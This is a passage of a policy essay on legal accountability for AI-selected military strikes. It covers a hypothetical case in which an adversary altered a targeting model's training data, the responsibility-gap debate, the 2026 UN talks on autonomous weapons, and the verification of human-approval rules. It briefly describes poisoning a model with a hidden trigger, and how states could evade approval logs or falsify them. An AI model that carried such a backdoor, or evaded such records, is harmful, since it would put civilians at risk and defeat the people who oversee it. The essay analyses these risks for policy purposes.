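In the earlier example, one alarm meant about an 8 percent chance that the system was compromised, and two independent alarms meant 89 percent. An officer who knows of two alarms and approves the strike without outside evidence takes a risk that is hard to defend as a mistake. The officer's responsibility is less clear after one alarm, but a one-in-twelve chance of compromise easily justifies a call to a drone operator. If the alarm went to the engineers and nobody told the officer, the fault lies with whoever designed the warning procedure.

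Lack of time is a good reason for limited checks when a missile is heading for a port, but a much weaker one when the possible target is a tanker parked outside a dairy, even if the coalition believes that a launcher would leave within ten minutes. Losing a target is a military disadvantage that counts in deciding which precautions are feasible, but it does not permit an attack while doubt about the target remains unresolved. A command that creates the shortage of time by proposing 5,000 targets a day cannot easily use it as a defence, because the people who set that pace were also required to take precautions.

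An order to trust the software moves much of the responsibility to whoever gave it. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An instruction to treat the software's labels as correct unless something contradicts them would probably not be manifestly unlawful, but an instruction to ignore drone video of people loading milk would be.

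### Whether this leaves a gap

Many campaigners and some lawyers argue that AI creates a responsibility gap. Criminal law requires a person with a guilty mind, but AI divides one decision among labellers, developers, testers, planners and the officer who approves it. Even if each person involved acts reasonably, or only a little carelessly, seven people can still die. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign delivered to UN talks in March, says that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. The UN human rights office has also raised concerns about accountability, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The Lieber Institute's analysis accepts part of this argument, because AI's speed and scale can reduce or eliminate meaningful human involvement, and its opacity makes the problem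 worse.

Those who reject the idea that AI creates a gap in legal responsibility argue that states, and everyone who plans or decides on an attack, already have legal duties whatever tools they use. A pilot with an outdated map can also kill civilians without committing a crime, but this leaves no gap because the state still has to answer for the missing precautions.

The reply is right that no new principle is needed to hold the coalition responsible. It is less convincing about criminal guilt. The gap there is real, although it existed before AI and partly reflects a sound refusal to punish people who were not at fault. AI widens the gap because one altered dataset can cause forty wrongful strikes, each approved by a different officer with a good excuse. Investigators may also be unable to tell sabotage from error, which lets both states deny responsibility.

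Creating new crimes would do little about this. It would be more effective to keep records and to have states promise compensation whenever an AI-selected strike kills civilians by mistake, whether or not anyone was to blame. That promise would also give states a financial reason to test their suppliers' data.

### Three positions on new rules

Governments agree that existing law applies to AI in war. They disagree about what to add to it, and mostly about autonomous weapons.

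| Position | Main supporters | A drone that picks its own launchers | Software that ranks targets for officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits others | The Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots, the UN secretary-general, and states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | Allowed within limits | Mostly outside the proposals |
| Voluntary international principles | The United States | Subject to national rules that follow the principles | Included only if the principles cover military AI in general |
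| Reliance on existing law and national guidelines | Russia, the United States and Türkiye | Subject to targeting law, and to weapon reviews where a state must hold them | Subject to targeting law when officers approve strikes |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, gives the most specific version of the treaty position. In a working paper for the September 2026 talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. This would exclude bridges, which become military objectives only through their use or location. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control. A compromised drone would fit that description, but this would be clear only after somebody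 had discovered the compromise.

The United States appears in two rows because it opposes binding rules and supports voluntary ones. In October it proposed a five-year process to draft a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a Mexican news report. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this position is calculated ambiguity.

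The argument over wording is largely about two phrases. Supporters of a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that people must keep real influence over each use of force. US Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before the weapon is launched.

The officer in the dairy case had the power to refuse but did not know that Arden had altered the model. Stop Killer Robots treats a user's "functional understanding" of the system as a key part of meaningful control, so by its standard the officer's control was seriously defective. Under the American phrase, a commander who had studied the test results and limited where the software could be used might well have met the standard. "Meaningful human control" is therefore the better standard for identifying what went wrong. But no officer can understand a trigger that nobody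 has found, so a strict reading would rule out every system that an enemy might have corrupted. The standard would need to specify which checks are enough.

### The UN talks and their result

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether it would be binding (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). The group's chair told the conference's preparatory committee that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Agreement came early on the 5th, but diplomats had officially stopped the clock.

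The chair's explanation of how the report defines an autonomous weapon matters for campaign software. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A system that attacks a "specific group of targets" falls outside the definition only if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name a category and the system picks the objects within it, the weapon counts as autonomous.

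The coalition's drone searches for any launcher of one model, so it falls within the definition. The ranking software is outside the definition because it does not attack anything. The difficult case is software that compiles 50 targets, sends them to armed drones and lets an officer approve the whole list with one click. Critics could argue that the officer did not determine the group of targets. The chair's remarks support that argument, although they record an understanding and are not binding.

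Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that human control and judgment are needed to comply with the law, but that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The final version drops references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

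Türkiye accepted the report with reservations. It stated that the terms "control" and "judgment" create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it added that weapon reviews would follow each country's own obligations. If other governments read the text the same way, the agreed wording will change little in practice.

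Support for a treaty is nevertheless broad. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, backed negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to Excélsior, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among those that abstained. In the full Assembly's most recent recorded vote, on 1 December 2025, the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Such resolutions express governments' views but do not oblige any government to give up a weapon.

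The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the treaty's review conference in November to open negotiations on binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding.

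Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts may now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements, but the states that oppose a treaty can still prevent one in 2028.

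### Decision-support systems and tampering

The treaty under discussion in the CCW talks would not have changed the law in the dairy case. An officer approved the strike, so the software was a decision-support system, which the treaty would not cover. An earlier draft, the experts' text of December 2025, moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move limited the duty to weapons that meet the definition, when it could otherwise have served as evidence of what all targeting requires.

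Other UN texts are broader but contain fewer obligations. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on AI in the military domain, which leaves room to discuss planning and targeting software but mainly arranges informal exchanges in Geneva. Another resolution comes closest to a rule for command software, because it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that it passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and that four nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against it.

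Tampering gets even less attention. In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which addresses it directly by saying that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The principle is voluntary, and a state can follow it without adopting any safeguards. The references to reliability and traceability dropped from the September report would have given some support to efforts against tampering, because a force that can trace its training data has a better chance of finding altered images.

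The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), might also have helped by having states refrain from acquiring or stockpiling autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures. Read literally, this would cover a drone that can no longer tell launchers from milk tankers, but it would still not cover the software that misled the officer.

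### Which limits outsiders could verify

A treaty is more useful if its members can check whether the others comply. This is hard with armed drones, because changing a software setting may be enough to let a drone that waits for an officer's approval attack by itself. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that, according to activists, some forces have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently. Outsiders would struggle to tell from wreckage and video whether a person approved a particular strike.

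The timing of a strike is only weak evidence of whether a person approved it. If a missile leaves half a second after a launcher comes into view, probably nobody approved the shot. If it leaves five minutes later, a careful officer could have approved it, or a program could have waited five minutes before firing.

| Limit | What outsiders could check | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Very little without access to records | Change a setting, or approve without looking |
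| Autonomous weapons do not target people | Software in captured weapons, and the pattern of victims | Load different software after an inspection |
| No autonomous attacks in towns | Where strikes landed | Claim that an officer approved them |
| Caps on the number, range or flight time of armed drones | Bases, factories, test flights and wreckage | Hide stocks or convert civilian drones |
| Every approval goes into a protected log | Whether the log is complete and unaltered | Keep some strikes off the log |

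Limits on hardware and on places are the easiest to verify. A cap on flight time also limits how long a drone can keep attacking after an enemy jams its link, so it reduces the harm from a compromise whether or not anyone is supervising. Such a cap can't be applied to ranking software, which has no range or flight time to measure.

Protected logs are the most promising way to check human approval, and they would also work for decision-support systems. Each day, a headquarters could give a neutral body the digital fingerprint of its log. The body could then detect later changes to the log without learning anything about the strikes. After the strike on the dairy, investigators could see which model was running, what evidence the officer opened and how long the review took. They could also check the log against physical evidence. If it lists 1,000 strikes but satellite images show 1,050 impact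 sites, the state would have to explain about 50 sites.

A state could write false log entries at the time of a strike, and even a genuine entry can't show whether the officer thought before clicking. Governments may also refuse inspection. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, which an inspector would need to establish that Arden had altered the model.

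A rule requiring a human in the loop is therefore useful mainly because it creates procedures and investigations inside each armed force. No state could rely on the rule as proof that an opponent was complying, and suspicion about compliance would add to the risk of escalation. States are somewhat more likely to accept inspection after an accident. A state that believes an enemy corrupted its system has its own reason to open the logs, since they may contain the best evidence that someone else shares the blame.
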